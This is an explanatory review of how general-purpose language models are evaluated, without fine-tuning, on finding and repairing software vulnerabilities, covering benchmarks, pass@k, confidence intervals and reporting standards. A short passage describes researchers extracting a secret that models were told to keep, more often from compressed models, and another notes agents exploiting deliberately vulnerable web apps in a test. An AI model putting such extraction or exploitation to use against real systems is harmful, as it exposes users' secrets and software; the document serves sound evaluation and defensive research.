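# Testing general-purpose language models on security-engineering tasks without fine-tuning: methods, baselines and limits

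## What are models asked to do in a security-engineering test?

Security engineers protect software from attack. They look for flaws in code, repair them, try to write new code without them, and maintain tests that would catch an old flaw if it came back. Since about 2021, researchers have tested large language models on parts of this work. These models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and code and respond to written instructions called prompts. Many of the experiments use a general-purpose model as released, with no extra training for the task.

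### A missing bounds check

Suppose a weather program keeps twelve monthly temperatures in a list, and a short function in the programming language C looks one of them up:

```c
int reading(int month) {
    return temps[month];
}
```

The places in the list run from 0 to 11. Nothing stops a caller from asking for place 40, and C does not check by itself. The program then reads whatever happens to lie in memory past the end of the list, which may be rubbish, may be somebody's private data, and may crash the program. If an outsider can choose the number, the function contains a vulnerability: a flaw that someone can exploit to expose data, tamper with it or knock the system over. The patch, meaning the change that removes the flaw, is a single line placed before the lookup:

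```c
if (month < 0 || month > 11) return -1;
```

Two public catalogues cover software flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists types of mistake, such as reading outside a list (CWE-125). The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) records individual cases, so the weather program's bug would get a CVE number if the program were a public product and someone reported the flaw. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that one CWE entry can be the root cause of many CVE records.

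A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or test that shows that the flaw exists. Here it could be a test that calls `reading(40)` and expects the answer -1. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. Memory bugs can be harder to detect this way because a program can read past the end of a list and keep running without any visible error. Researchers therefore often build the program with a sanitizer, which adds a check before each memory access and stops the program with a report when the address is invalid.

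### The four task families

Most security-engineering tests of language models fit one of four patterns. The patterns differ in what the model receives, what it should return, and what determines whether its answer is correct (the oracle).

| Task | Input | Expected output | Usual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging code | A function, file or whole project | "Vulnerable" or "safe", sometimes with the CWE type or the faulty line | A label that the makers of the data set attached to the code |
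| Repairing code | Vulnerable code, often with the location and a bug report | A patch | The PoC no longer triggers the flaw, and the project's own tests still pass |
| Writing code securely | A description of a feature, or the start of a program | Working code without the weakness | Functional tests plus a static analyser (a program that looks for faults without running the code) or security tests |
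| Maintaining security tests | A test or PoC that works on one version of the software, and a different version | A test that works on the different version | Running the test, often with human review |

Judging code has the simplest answer format, but the question can be unfair. For example, `reading` is arguably not vulnerable if all the code that calls it checks the month first, but a model shown only those three lines lacks the information to decide. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024), a review whose 2026 version covers 102 studies, lists missing context among the recurring problems of this task, since the deciding detail is often in another file.

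In a repair test, the researcher usually already knows about the flaw and may tell the model where it is. The oracle needs both of its halves, though a patch that passes both can still be wrong. Deleting the function would stop `reading(40)` from doing harm, and only the project's ordinary tests would show that the weather program no longer worked.

Newly written code also has to be both functional and secure. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, propose counting a task as solved only when a single candidate program passes both the functional tests and the security checks. Averaging two separate scores could hide a complete failure on one of them. They also caution against treating the absence of analyser warnings as proof of security.

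Test maintenance is the least familiar of the four. If the next version of the weather program renames `reading` and reports an error instead of returning -1, the old security test breaks even though the bounds check is still in place, and somebody has to update it. A maintainer may also need to adapt a test to an older version, to find out whether it has the same flaw, when the existing test does not run there. *CrossPloit* (2026) is a set of such tasks for web software written in Python. An earlier project, Diffploit, covered Java libraries with 689 tasks from 102 CVEs. The *CrossPloit* team runs each migrated PoC in an isolated environment and then has people review whether the disclosed flaw caused the observed effect, because software can fail for unrelated reasons. The purpose is defensive, since vulnerability databases sometimes list an affected version as unaffected and a working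 test exposes the error.

These families cover only part of what researchers have tried. *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 300 works, also describes the use of models to sort threat reports, analyse malware and look for anomalies in network traffic. Its categories include detection, repair and secure code generation, but it has no separate category for keeping security tests up to date.

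### What "zero-shot" means

Papers describe many of these tests as zero-shot, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

"Zero-shot" often refers to the prompt. Basic and Giaretta define zero-shot prompting as giving the model an instruction with no worked examples of the task. Few-shot prompting includes some examples, such as code snippets with their flaws identified, before asking the model to judge a new snippet. Basic and Giaretta list 30 studies that used zero-shot prompts to find or fix vulnerabilities, more than for any other technique, though often only as a baseline for evaluating more elaborate methods.

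Elsewhere, "zero-shot" refers to training. Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, called their setting zero-shot because nobody had trained the models to repair vulnerabilities. This included a model the team had built itself and trained on general C and C++ code. Lin and colleagues likewise group zero-shot and few-shot prompting together, because neither changes the model's parameters, and separate both from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task.

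Zero-shot can also mean, more loosely, one prompt and one answer, with no tools and no second try. Basic and Giaretta use the term this way when they contrast a single "zero-shot" request to approve or reject a piece of code with a method in which the model assesses security and function separately before deciding. They also contrast the "zero-shot" repair method of Pearce and colleagues with VRpilot, which has the model reason about the flaw and then gives it compiler and test results to revise its patch. VRpilot produced 14% more correct fixes for C and 7.6% more for Java.

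A model that can run a debugger and make fifty attempts may therefore be zero-shot only in the sense that it was not trained for the task. It is clearest to use "zero-shot" only for a model used as released, with instructions but no worked examples and no training for the task, to write "without fine-tuning" where a paper means only that, and to report tools and retries separately. The label still doesn't fully describe an evaluation, which Lin and colleagues divide into seven components: the task, the context supplied, the model and its adaptation, the tools, the validators, the budget for attempts, and any human help. Two scores are directly comparable only if differences in all of these are controlled or accounted for.

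### Why researchers skip the training

The plainest reason not to fine-tune a model for repair is that fine-tuning requires a collection of flawed programs with their correct fixes, plus the hardware to train on them. Pearce and colleagues spent a month training their own model on four graphics processors, and it was still far smaller than the commercial models. They queried the commercial models over the internet from an ordinary desktop computer.

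Testing a model without fine-tuning also gives results close to what any user would get. A developer who pastes a function into a chat window has no fine-tuned version of the model and probably no worked examples.

A model fine-tuned on one data set may learn patterns that don't carry over to new work. Basic and Giaretta cite a study in which a fine-tuned model, CodeLlama-7B, performed much worse on real projects that were absent from its training data. A general-purpose model has no task-specific training, so its success looks more like transferable skill, but this evidence is weakened by the possibility that the model saw the test's code, or even the official fix, in the public code it learned from. Other ways of prompting usually do better than zero-shot prompting, so a zero-shot score is closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to a full measure of it.

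### The first zero-shot repair study

Pearce and colleagues, at New York University and the University of Calgary, were the first to evaluate how well language models repair security bugs without being fine-tuned for the task. They tested three commercial models from OpenAI's Codex family and two from AI21, plus an open model and one of their own. The experiment had three stages of increasing realism.

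The synthetic stage used 117 small buggy programs that Codex had written. Of these, 95 could write past the end of a piece of memory and 22 left a database query open to manipulation. The team fed each program back to Codex models with a comment describing the bug, varied the settings that control the output's randomness, and collected 58,500 candidate patches. They used CodeQL, the static analyser that had found the bugs, to check whether each patch had removed the bug, and ran functional tests to check that the program still worked. About 6% of the patches (3,688) succeeded. For the memory bug, 2.2% of the patches that compiled succeeded. The models had produced safe code more often when they wrote these programs from scratch than when they were given a faulty version to correct.

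The researchers then wrote seven short programs by hand, each with a different weakness, and varied how much the prompt revealed, from nothing to the faulty code plus the analyser's message. One program, similar to the weather example, looked up a vehicle's ID in a list without checking bounds. The strongest Codex model fixed it in 12 of 48 compiling attempts with no hint, and in 46 of 50 with the fullest prompt. More information did not always help. On a Python program that failed to validate a web address properly, the same model's successes fell from 43 in 50 with no hint to 4 in 50 with the fullest prompt.

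Across these two stages, the models together repaired every scenario, hence the study's headline figure of 100%. A scenario counted as repaired if any combination of model and prompt worked at least once over a great many attempts, so the figure is not a success rate for a single try.

The last stage used 12 real vulnerabilities, each with a CVE number, from three widely used C projects that handle images and XML files. The researchers told the models exactly where the original developers had fixed each one. They counted a vulnerability as repaired if a patched program passed the project's tests and no longer crashed under a sanitizer on the proof-of-concept input. By that measure, the models repaired 8 of the 12, and 982 of their 19,600 patches succeeded. ExtractFix, a specialised repair tool, had repaired 10.

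Then the team read the models' highest-confidence patches. Some matched the developers' own fix. Others removed the crash but introduced a new bug that the project's tests did not catch. For two of the eight vulnerabilities, every patch they read was unreasonable, which leaves six with a plausible repair. One correct patch from the team's own model turned out to be in that model's training data. Pearce and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet ready to provide real value in program repair. That judgement fits their evidence, especially since the models did not have to find the bugs.

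### From Codex to the models of December 2026

Part of the difficulty in 2021 was that models could take in little code at once. The Codex models accepted at most 2,048 or 4,096 tokens (a token is a few characters of text), and one of the files they had to repair was more than 15,000 lines long, so the researchers had to cut most of the code. That limit is largely gone. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, an independent testing firm's profile of Anthropic's current model, lists a capacity of one million tokens.

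Much of the published research on security tasks falls between those dates and uses two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both are now several generations old, so their scores show how models performed in 2024 and 2025.

In mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's general index with 65 points. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind the leader at the time and named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash among the strongest models whose weights were already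 available. The order at the top depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks that includes cybersecurity.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives more direct evidence of security skill than a general ranking does. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result does not show how the public versions behave. It has not yet published a Zero Energy result for Claude Fable 5.2 or any other company's leading model.

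## How does a zero-shot run become a score?

AISI's choice to disable the models' safeguards is one of many decisions behind a score, and most of the others are less visible. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model can repair functions like the weather program's `reading`. Each step of the test can change the score. The researcher has to pick the functions and a version of the model, write a prompt, and decide how much surrounding code to include. They then set the model's randomness, the number of tries, and a cut-off for each try. Finally, they extract the patch from each reply, check it, and count the successes.

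### Tasks and model

A model's score for the same skill can vary widely with the choice of tasks. *Defects4C* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) collects 350 faults from real C and C++ projects, 102 of them vulnerabilities. Each comes with a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the developers' fix. GPT-4 repaired 9% of these faults in a single attempt. On CodeFlaws, a set of bugs from programming contests, it repaired 93%.

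The next choice is the model snapshot. A name like GPT-4 covers several snapshots, which are fixed versions with their own identifiers. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran a published method for detecting hateful posts on different GPT-4 snapshots. One caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%, apparently because the second applied a stricter definition of hate. Detecting hateful posts isn't a security-engineering task, but coding scores also change between versions. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), an update to DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025 raised its score on the coding test LiveCodeBench from 39.2 to 49.2, though users kept calling the model by the same name.

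Open-weight models add another complication because people often run them compressed, with each parameter stored at lower precision (quantisation). Evertz and colleagues told models to keep a secret and then tried to extract it. One distribution of CodeLlama 7B revealed the secret in 18% of attempts when uncompressed and in 70% at the heaviest compression.

### Prompt and context

In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) tested coding agents, which are models with tools for running commands and revising their own work. They mainly tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which shares its name with the company's 2021 models. The test set, XBOW, contains 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. Each application hides a random string that the agent can reach only by exploiting the flaw, and a task counts as solved if the string appears in the agent's output.

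On the first pass through the set, Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks with its default prompt, 64 with a detailed security prompt, and 60 with a second security prompt that was delivered differently. The extra advice seems to have hurt, but Codex solved 68 tasks on a second pass with the second security prompt and nothing changed, which suggests that some of the gap is noise.

Smaller changes to the prompt may also affect the score. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, gave the same Claude model two different agent names in its instructions, and it scored 0.99 with one and 0.79 with the other. They suspect the name caused the difference, but with only ten tasks, the gap amounts to about two tasks. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite a finding that prompt formatting alone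 can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

If researchers try several prompt wordings and choose the best one using the same tasks they report, the score overstates how well the model performs. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends, as a starting point, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping the rest unseen until the final run.

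The score also depends on how much code goes into the prompt. In three widely used data sets, Evertz and colleagues found that about half of the vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens. Of the 15 detection papers they reviewed, eight used at least one model that could read no more than that. If the faulty line comes after the cutoff, the model cannot find it. With current models, researchers mostly choose how much code to include, for example whether to add the code that calls `reading`.

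### Temperature, attempts and limits

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. At a temperature setting of zero, it always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make it more likely to pick others, so its answers vary more. In *Defects4C*, raising GPT-3.5's temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered its single-attempt repair rate from 7.9% to 7.1%, but roughly doubled its estimated chance of fixing a fault at least once in 100 attempts, from 19.5% to 38.9%. The best temperature therefore depends on how many attempts the user will make. Even at zero, answers can differ between runs because the way a provider batches requests can alter the output.

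The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues showed models the error messages from their failed patches and let them try again. To save money, they allowed GPT-4 two attempts per fault and most other models ten. GPT-4 fixed 5 of the 248 ordinary bugs, while the older GPT-3.5 fixed 27. Wang and colleagues expect GPT-4 would have done better with more attempts, so the result is weak evidence of which model is stronger.

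Agents also need a limit on time or money, or they may keep going indefinitely. Dhakal and colleagues let GPT-5.5 spend up to $5 per task. It solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each, and 93 for $1.50 or less. These counts only approximate the results of setting those lower limits, because an agent with a smaller budget might have worked differently.

### From reply to verdict

Models wrap their code in explanations and formatting marks, so a script has to extract the part that will run. This step can change which model scores higher. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave 50 programming problems to two versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version solved 52%. The June version scored only 10% because it had started to put formatting marks around its code, which made the code invalid. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version scored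 70% and the March version still scored 52%.

Length limits can also cut answers short. In *Defects4C*, about 19% of one CodeLlama model's patches were incomplete because the model used up its 2,048-token limit on explanation.

The oracle then checks whether the extracted answer is correct. A stricter oracle can lower the number of answers counted as correct, as happened when Pearce and colleagues read the patches after running automatic checks.

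Even with a fixed oracle, the score depends on how test results are counted. Jiang and colleagues ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in software projects. On average, its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests for a task, but only one of the five patches passed everything it needed to. The score is therefore 80% if it averages the share of tests passed, or 20% if it counts only fully successful patches. The stricter count makes more sense for a security repair, since the one failing test may be the one that checks the vulnerability.

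### One attempt, many attempts, every attempt

Three success rates are in common use. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt solves a task, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. The strictest, "solved in every attempt", excludes a task if even one attempt fails.

To measure pass@5, a researcher could make five attempts and see whether any of them works, but the result would depend heavily on luck. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the Codex models, gives a steadier method. The researcher makes n attempts, where n is at least k and preferably much larger, counts the c successes, and calculates:

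```
pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the chance that k attempts chosen at random include no success.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts, chosen at random from those a model made, succeeds. If a model makes 10 attempts at a repair and 3 succeed, pass@1 is 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The chance that all five chosen attempts succeed is zero, since there were only three successes. With several tasks, the researcher calculates pass@k for each task and averages the results.

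Calculating pass@5 directly from the observed success rate of single attempts gives a result that is too low on average. If 30% of attempts succeed, this method puts the probability that five attempts all fail at 0.7⁵, and therefore pass@5 at 83%. But the 30% is itself only an estimate. Pass@5 rises more slowly as the success rate increases, so underestimating the success rate lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

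The formula also gives a wrong score if n is not the number of attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe evaluations that set n to the number of unit tests instead. A single program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 98%, although the program doesn't work.

The results of Dhakal and colleagues show how far the three measures can differ. The table gives how many of the 104 XBOW tasks Codex solved with each of three successive models.

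| Model | Cost limit per task | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.75 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.50 | 84 | 82 | 92 | 74 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Between the two passes, 22 of GPT-5's results changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse, even though its total stayed the same. Only six changed for GPT-5.5, partly because it failed so few tasks.

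A developer who takes the first answer should look at pass@1. *HPC-Coder-V2* (2024), a study of models that write parallel programs, uses it for this reason, and Jiang and colleagues point out that engineers normally run a coding agent once and need it to work. Pass@k suits somebody who can check many answers with little effort, such as a team that has a proof of concept and a good test suite and can try fifty patches overnight. It assumes that the check accepts correct patches. If the check also accepts bad ones, the team may well install one of those. For a system that installs patches without human review, the number of tasks solved in every attempt is more relevant.

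### How much can 23 tasks show?

Security test sets are often small. Suppose a model solves 5 of 23 tasks, or 21.7%. Another 23 tasks of the same kind would probably give a different figure, and a confidence interval shows how different it might be. If a researcher repeated the test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The usual textbook formula works badly with small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) presents the Wilson interval as a better choice for small sets of tasks. For a success rate p on N tasks, the interval runs from the centre minus the half-width to the centre plus the half-width:

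```
centre     = (p + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)
half-width = z / (1 + z²/N) × √( p(1−p)/N + z²/4N² )
```

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.217 and N = 23, the centre is (0.217 + 0.084) / 1.167 = 0.258 and the half-width is 0.161. The interval runs from about 10% to 42%, so the result is consistent with a model that solves one task in ten or one that solves two in five.

The textbook formula would give 5% to 39% here. Its difference from the Wilson interval matters more when a score is near 0% or 100%. For a detector that catches 88% of 30 known cases, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a textbook interval of 76.3% to 99.6% and a Wilson interval of 71.9% to 95.5%. If a model solves none of 23 tasks, the textbook interval is 0% to 0%, as if the model were certain to fail every time, while the Wilson interval is 0% to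 14%.

Neither formula accounts for a badly chosen prompt or a weak oracle. Both also treat the tasks as independent, which they aren't if many come from the same project. Ten attempts at each of 23 tasks are likewise not equivalent to 230 independent tasks. The US standards agency NIST has proposed more elaborate statistical models, which in many cases measure the uncertainty more precisely, and has demonstrated them on results from 22 language models.

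### Comparing two models

When two models attempt the same tasks, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that exactly one model solves, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't help determine which model is better. If the models are equally good, each of the remaining tasks is like a fair coin toss, and each model should solve about half of them. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the models were equally good.

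Suppose model A solves 40 of 100 tasks and model B solves 30. If A alone solves 12 tasks and B alone solves 2, the p-value is about 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence for A. If A alone solves 30 and B alone solves 20, the totals are the same, but the p-value is about 0.20 and the lead could easily be luck. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper reports only the totals.

Dhakal and colleagues used a paired test to compare Codex with two other coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, all running GPT-5. On the first pass, Codex solved 70 tasks and OpenCode solved 57. The test gives a p-value of 0.015 for this difference, even though the separate Wilson intervals, roughly 58–76% and 45–64%, overlap. For Codex against Pi, which solved 58 tasks, the p-value is 0.023.

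A difference between two success rates can be stated in percentage points or as a relative change. If a new prompt raises a model's success rate from 10% to 15%, the gain is 5 percentage points, or 50% relative to the starting rate. A rise from 80% to 85% is also 5 points, but a relative improvement of only about 6%. A claim that a method is "50% better" therefore means little without the starting rate. In the XBOW study, a specialised system called MAPTA had a published score of 76.9%, against an average of 67.3% for Codex with the same model. Dhakal and colleagues report this as a gap of 9.6 percentage points, which is equivalent to a relative improvement of about 14% over Codex.

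### What a paper must report

Many papers omit details needed to repeat their experiments. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They could not identify the exact model in 53 of the papers, and none of those 53 mentioned the problem. Baltes and colleagues describe an attempt to repeat software-engineering studies from 2024. Of the 18 studies that used OpenAI models and had published their materials, only five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

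Several groups have now published advice on what to record, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft standard until March 2026. Between them, Evertz, Baltes, Dhakal and their colleagues and the International Network ask for most of the following:

- the version of the task set, and any tasks that the researchers left out or repaired (Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of their 104);
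- the model's full dated identifier, the provider and the dates of the runs, or for an open-weight model the exact release and its quantisation;
- the complete prompts, and the separate tasks used for tuning them;
- the context supplied, and how often it exceeded the model's limit;
- the temperature, the reasoning effort (a setting for how long the model works before it answers), the maximum output length, and whether safeguards were on;
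- the tools, the number of attempts, and the limits on time and cost;
- the code for extracting and scoring answers, plus a comparison with human judgement if another model did the scoring;
- the result of every attempt at every task, with logs, an interval for the overall rate, and the rule for combining attempts.

The dated identifier is easy to report and soon goes out of date. During 2025 the name "deepseek-chat" referred to six different models in turn, from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V3.2, so a paper that gives only that name and the year doesn't identify the model tested. OpenAI's "chat-latest" also refers to different models over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT-5 was tested twice under one such name, two months apart, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations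 reversed.

A model can become unavailable even if a study records its precise identifier. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and the August and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. After that, outsiders can check the logs of a GPT-4o study but generally won't be able to rerun it. DeepSeek-V3 is easier to preserve because its weights are open. Baltes and colleagues recommend including at least one open model as a baseline in every study.

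## How well do models find vulnerabilities in code they are shown?

Judging code is the easiest of the four tasks to score, because the answer can be a single word. Researchers also use it to test whether a model understands code. To decide whether `reading` is safe, a reader has to work out where `month` comes from, which values it can take, and whether anything rejects the bad ones before the lookup. But a model can get the right answer without this analysis, for example by treating every list lookup in C as suspect. Tests differ in how well they detect this and in how much code they show the model.

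### A function, a file or a repository

Many academic tests show the model a single function, because functions are short and researchers can collect them in bulk from public security fixes. But the model then can't see the function's callers, which may already have checked the input, or the code that uses its result. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, warn that such a test "may be asking an impossible question", and that even a person would struggle with it.

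Showing the model a whole file adds the neighbouring functions, but the check that determines whether the code is vulnerable may still be in another file. A repository includes all the project's code, but it can run to millions of lines, so the model has to choose which files to open and will miss flaws in those it never reads. Researchers also can't count the flaws a model missed in a live project, because nobody knows how many the project contains.

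### Precision, recall and the base rate

Four measures appear in almost every detection study:

```
recall              = vulnerable items flagged / all vulnerable items
precision           = vulnerable items flagged / all items flagged
false-positive rate = safe items flagged / all safe items
F1                  = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high.

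Precision depends heavily on how rare vulnerabilities are. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and 1% of them are vulnerable. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions, but also 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 80 of its 1,070 alarms, about 7.5%, are real. A reviewer would read about 13 flagged functions for every vulnerable one found.

Many test sets are balanced, with as many vulnerable items as safe ones. The same detector looks far better there:

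| | 1% vulnerable | 50% vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 80 of 100 | 4,000 of 5,000 |
| Safe functions flagged | 990 of 9,900 | 500 of 5,000 |
| Precision | 7.5% | 88.9% |
| F1 | 13.7% | 84.2% |

Real false-positive rates can be much higher than 10%. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, flagged 76% of 1,325 safe Java samples in a zero-shot test. At that rate, even a detector that caught every flaw in the example project would have about 1.3% precision.

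Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, overstates how well a model detects vulnerabilities when most code is safe. A program that always answers "safe" would be 99% accurate on the example project. It would be 97.3% accurate on the main test set of Ding and colleagues, where five models trained for the task all scored slightly lower. The team recommends a stricter measure, the share of vulnerabilities missed when the false-positive rate is held to 0.5% or less. Under that limit, the same five models missed about nine in ten vulnerabilities.

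### A zero-shot test on Java files

In *From Large to Mammoth* (NDSS security conference, 2025), Lin and Mohaisen tested models on whole files. They collected 140 vulnerable Java files from open-source projects, plus the fixed version of each, and removed the comments. They told the model in the prompt that it was an expert Java programmer and asked for a yes or no with a short reason, without giving any worked examples.

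In the first round, the models saw only vulnerable files, so a program that answered yes every time would have flagged 100% of them. One small version of Google's Gemma flagged 79% and GPT-4 flagged 38%. These results don't support Lin and Mohaisen's suggestion that open models can beat proprietary ones.

The second round included the fixed files but left out GPT-4. The highest F1 was 58%, from a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters. Flagging every file as vulnerable would have scored 66.7%, with 50% precision and 100% recall. Gemma's published scores imply that it caught 109 of the 140 vulnerable files and got 127 of the 140 fixed ones wrong, mostly by flagging them, though answers that did not address the question also counted as wrong. CodeGemma, a related model trained further on code, caught 68 vulnerable files and got 36 fixed ones wrong. It was clearly better at separating the two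 groups, even though its F1 was lower, at 56%.

The models did even worse at identifying which flaw the code had. When asked for the CVE number and a description, none correctly identified more than one of the 140 cases. Adding two worked examples to the yes-or-no prompt lowered the larger Gemma's F1 from 58% to 45%, possibly because the examples left too little room for the code.

Some of the errors may come from wrong labels. The 140 pairs come from only 74 vulnerabilities, so some fixes changed several files, and a file can change in a security fix without containing the flaw. Labels are a bigger worry in a follow-up test on 200 C and C++ files, where the best F1 was 35%. Those files came from Big-Vul, and Ding and colleagues cite a check in which only 25% of the functions that Big-Vul labels vulnerable were. Labels for whole files are probably more accurate, since the flaw only has to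 be somewhere in the file. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### The same function before and after its fix

In an ordinary test set, the vulnerable and safe examples may differ in length, style or subject, and a model can use those differences to tell them apart. A paired test removes most of them, because the model is given the same function before and after its fix, in separate prompts. The pair counts as correct only if the model flags the old version and clears the new one. The two versions of `reading` differ by one line, so a model that flags every list lookup would flag both and get the pair wrong.

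PrimeVul, a data set Ding and colleagues released in March 2024, made this test widely known. It includes 5,480 pairs of C and C++ functions, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. To avoid wrong labels, the team kept a function only if it was the only one the fix changed or if the public description of the flaw pointed to it. In hand checks, 86% of the labels were correct under the first rule and 92% under the second.

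The team gave GPT-4 the 564 test pairs and asked it to reason step by step.

| Verdict on the pair | GPT-4 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 12.9% | 22.7% |
| Both flagged as vulnerable | 54.3% | 26.2% |
| Both cleared as safe | 24.5% | 26.4% |
| Both versions wrong | 8.3% | 24.7% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could not even outperform guessing. That is true of the headline score, but the score slightly understates the model's ability. Random guesses differ between the two versions about half the time, whereas GPT-4 usually gave both the same verdict. When its verdicts differed, it correctly flagged the vulnerable version in 73 pairs and wrongly flagged the other in 47. GPT-4 could therefore tell the versions apart to some extent, though far too rarely to be useful.

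Detectors trained to find vulnerabilities can do worse. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) finds that they often rate the fixed version of code as more vulnerable than the original, mainly because they rely on the code's length.

One proposed remedy is to show the model similar flaws from the past. Vul-RAG does this by retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. The model first summarises what a function does. The system then looks up past vulnerabilities in functions with a similar purpose, and the model checks for each one whether the new code has the same cause and lacks the same fix. In the Vul-RAG paper, GPT-4o got 32% of pairs right with this method, against 25% for chance.

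*Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, 2026) reran the system with open-weight models on the original 586 pairs from the Linux kernel. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B matched its published score of 26%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 22%, below its published 30%, and 21 of the longer functions exhausted the memory of eight large graphics processors. Three reasoning models shared the best score among the newer models, 29%. Size made little difference, with a 4-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model both scoring 25%.

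Kaniewski and colleagues call this a plateau. The 95% Wilson interval for 29% runs from about 25.5% to 32.8%, so the lead over chance is small and uncertain. The headline figure again understates the models' skill somewhat. The other scores of QwQ-32B, one of the best models, imply that it reversed only about 9% of pairs and gave both versions the same verdict in most of the rest. The team also kept the original store of past flaws, written by an old GPT-3.5 model, and this may have lowered every model's score.

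Larger models have not clearly risen above the plateau. Kaniewski and colleagues cite a study of Java vulnerabilities in which DeepSeek-V3.1 got 16.7% of pairs right, GPT-5 23.1% and Llama 4 Maverick 32.4%. Researchers still use PrimeVul's pairs. For example, *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) compares several retrieval-based detectors on them.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested DeepSeek's 2026 models on 187 PrimeVul pairs with flaws that should be visible inside a single function, such as reading outside a list. Without other tools, DeepSeek's flash model found 45% of the vulnerable versions and flagged roughly 27% of the fixed ones. With reasoning switched on, it found 78% but cleared only 36% of the fixed versions. Reasoning made the model more likely to flag both versions, but no better at telling them apart. Liu and Gao had to use the lowest reasoning setting because at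 the default setting the models often ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. None of these paired studies includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Searching whole repositories

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two general coding agents with specialised detectors built on language models and with ordinary static analysers. Each tool searched entire projects for vulnerabilities. The agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no internet access. The C and C++ part of the test contained 110 known vulnerabilities, all of them memory leaks, use-after-free errors or null pointer dereferences.

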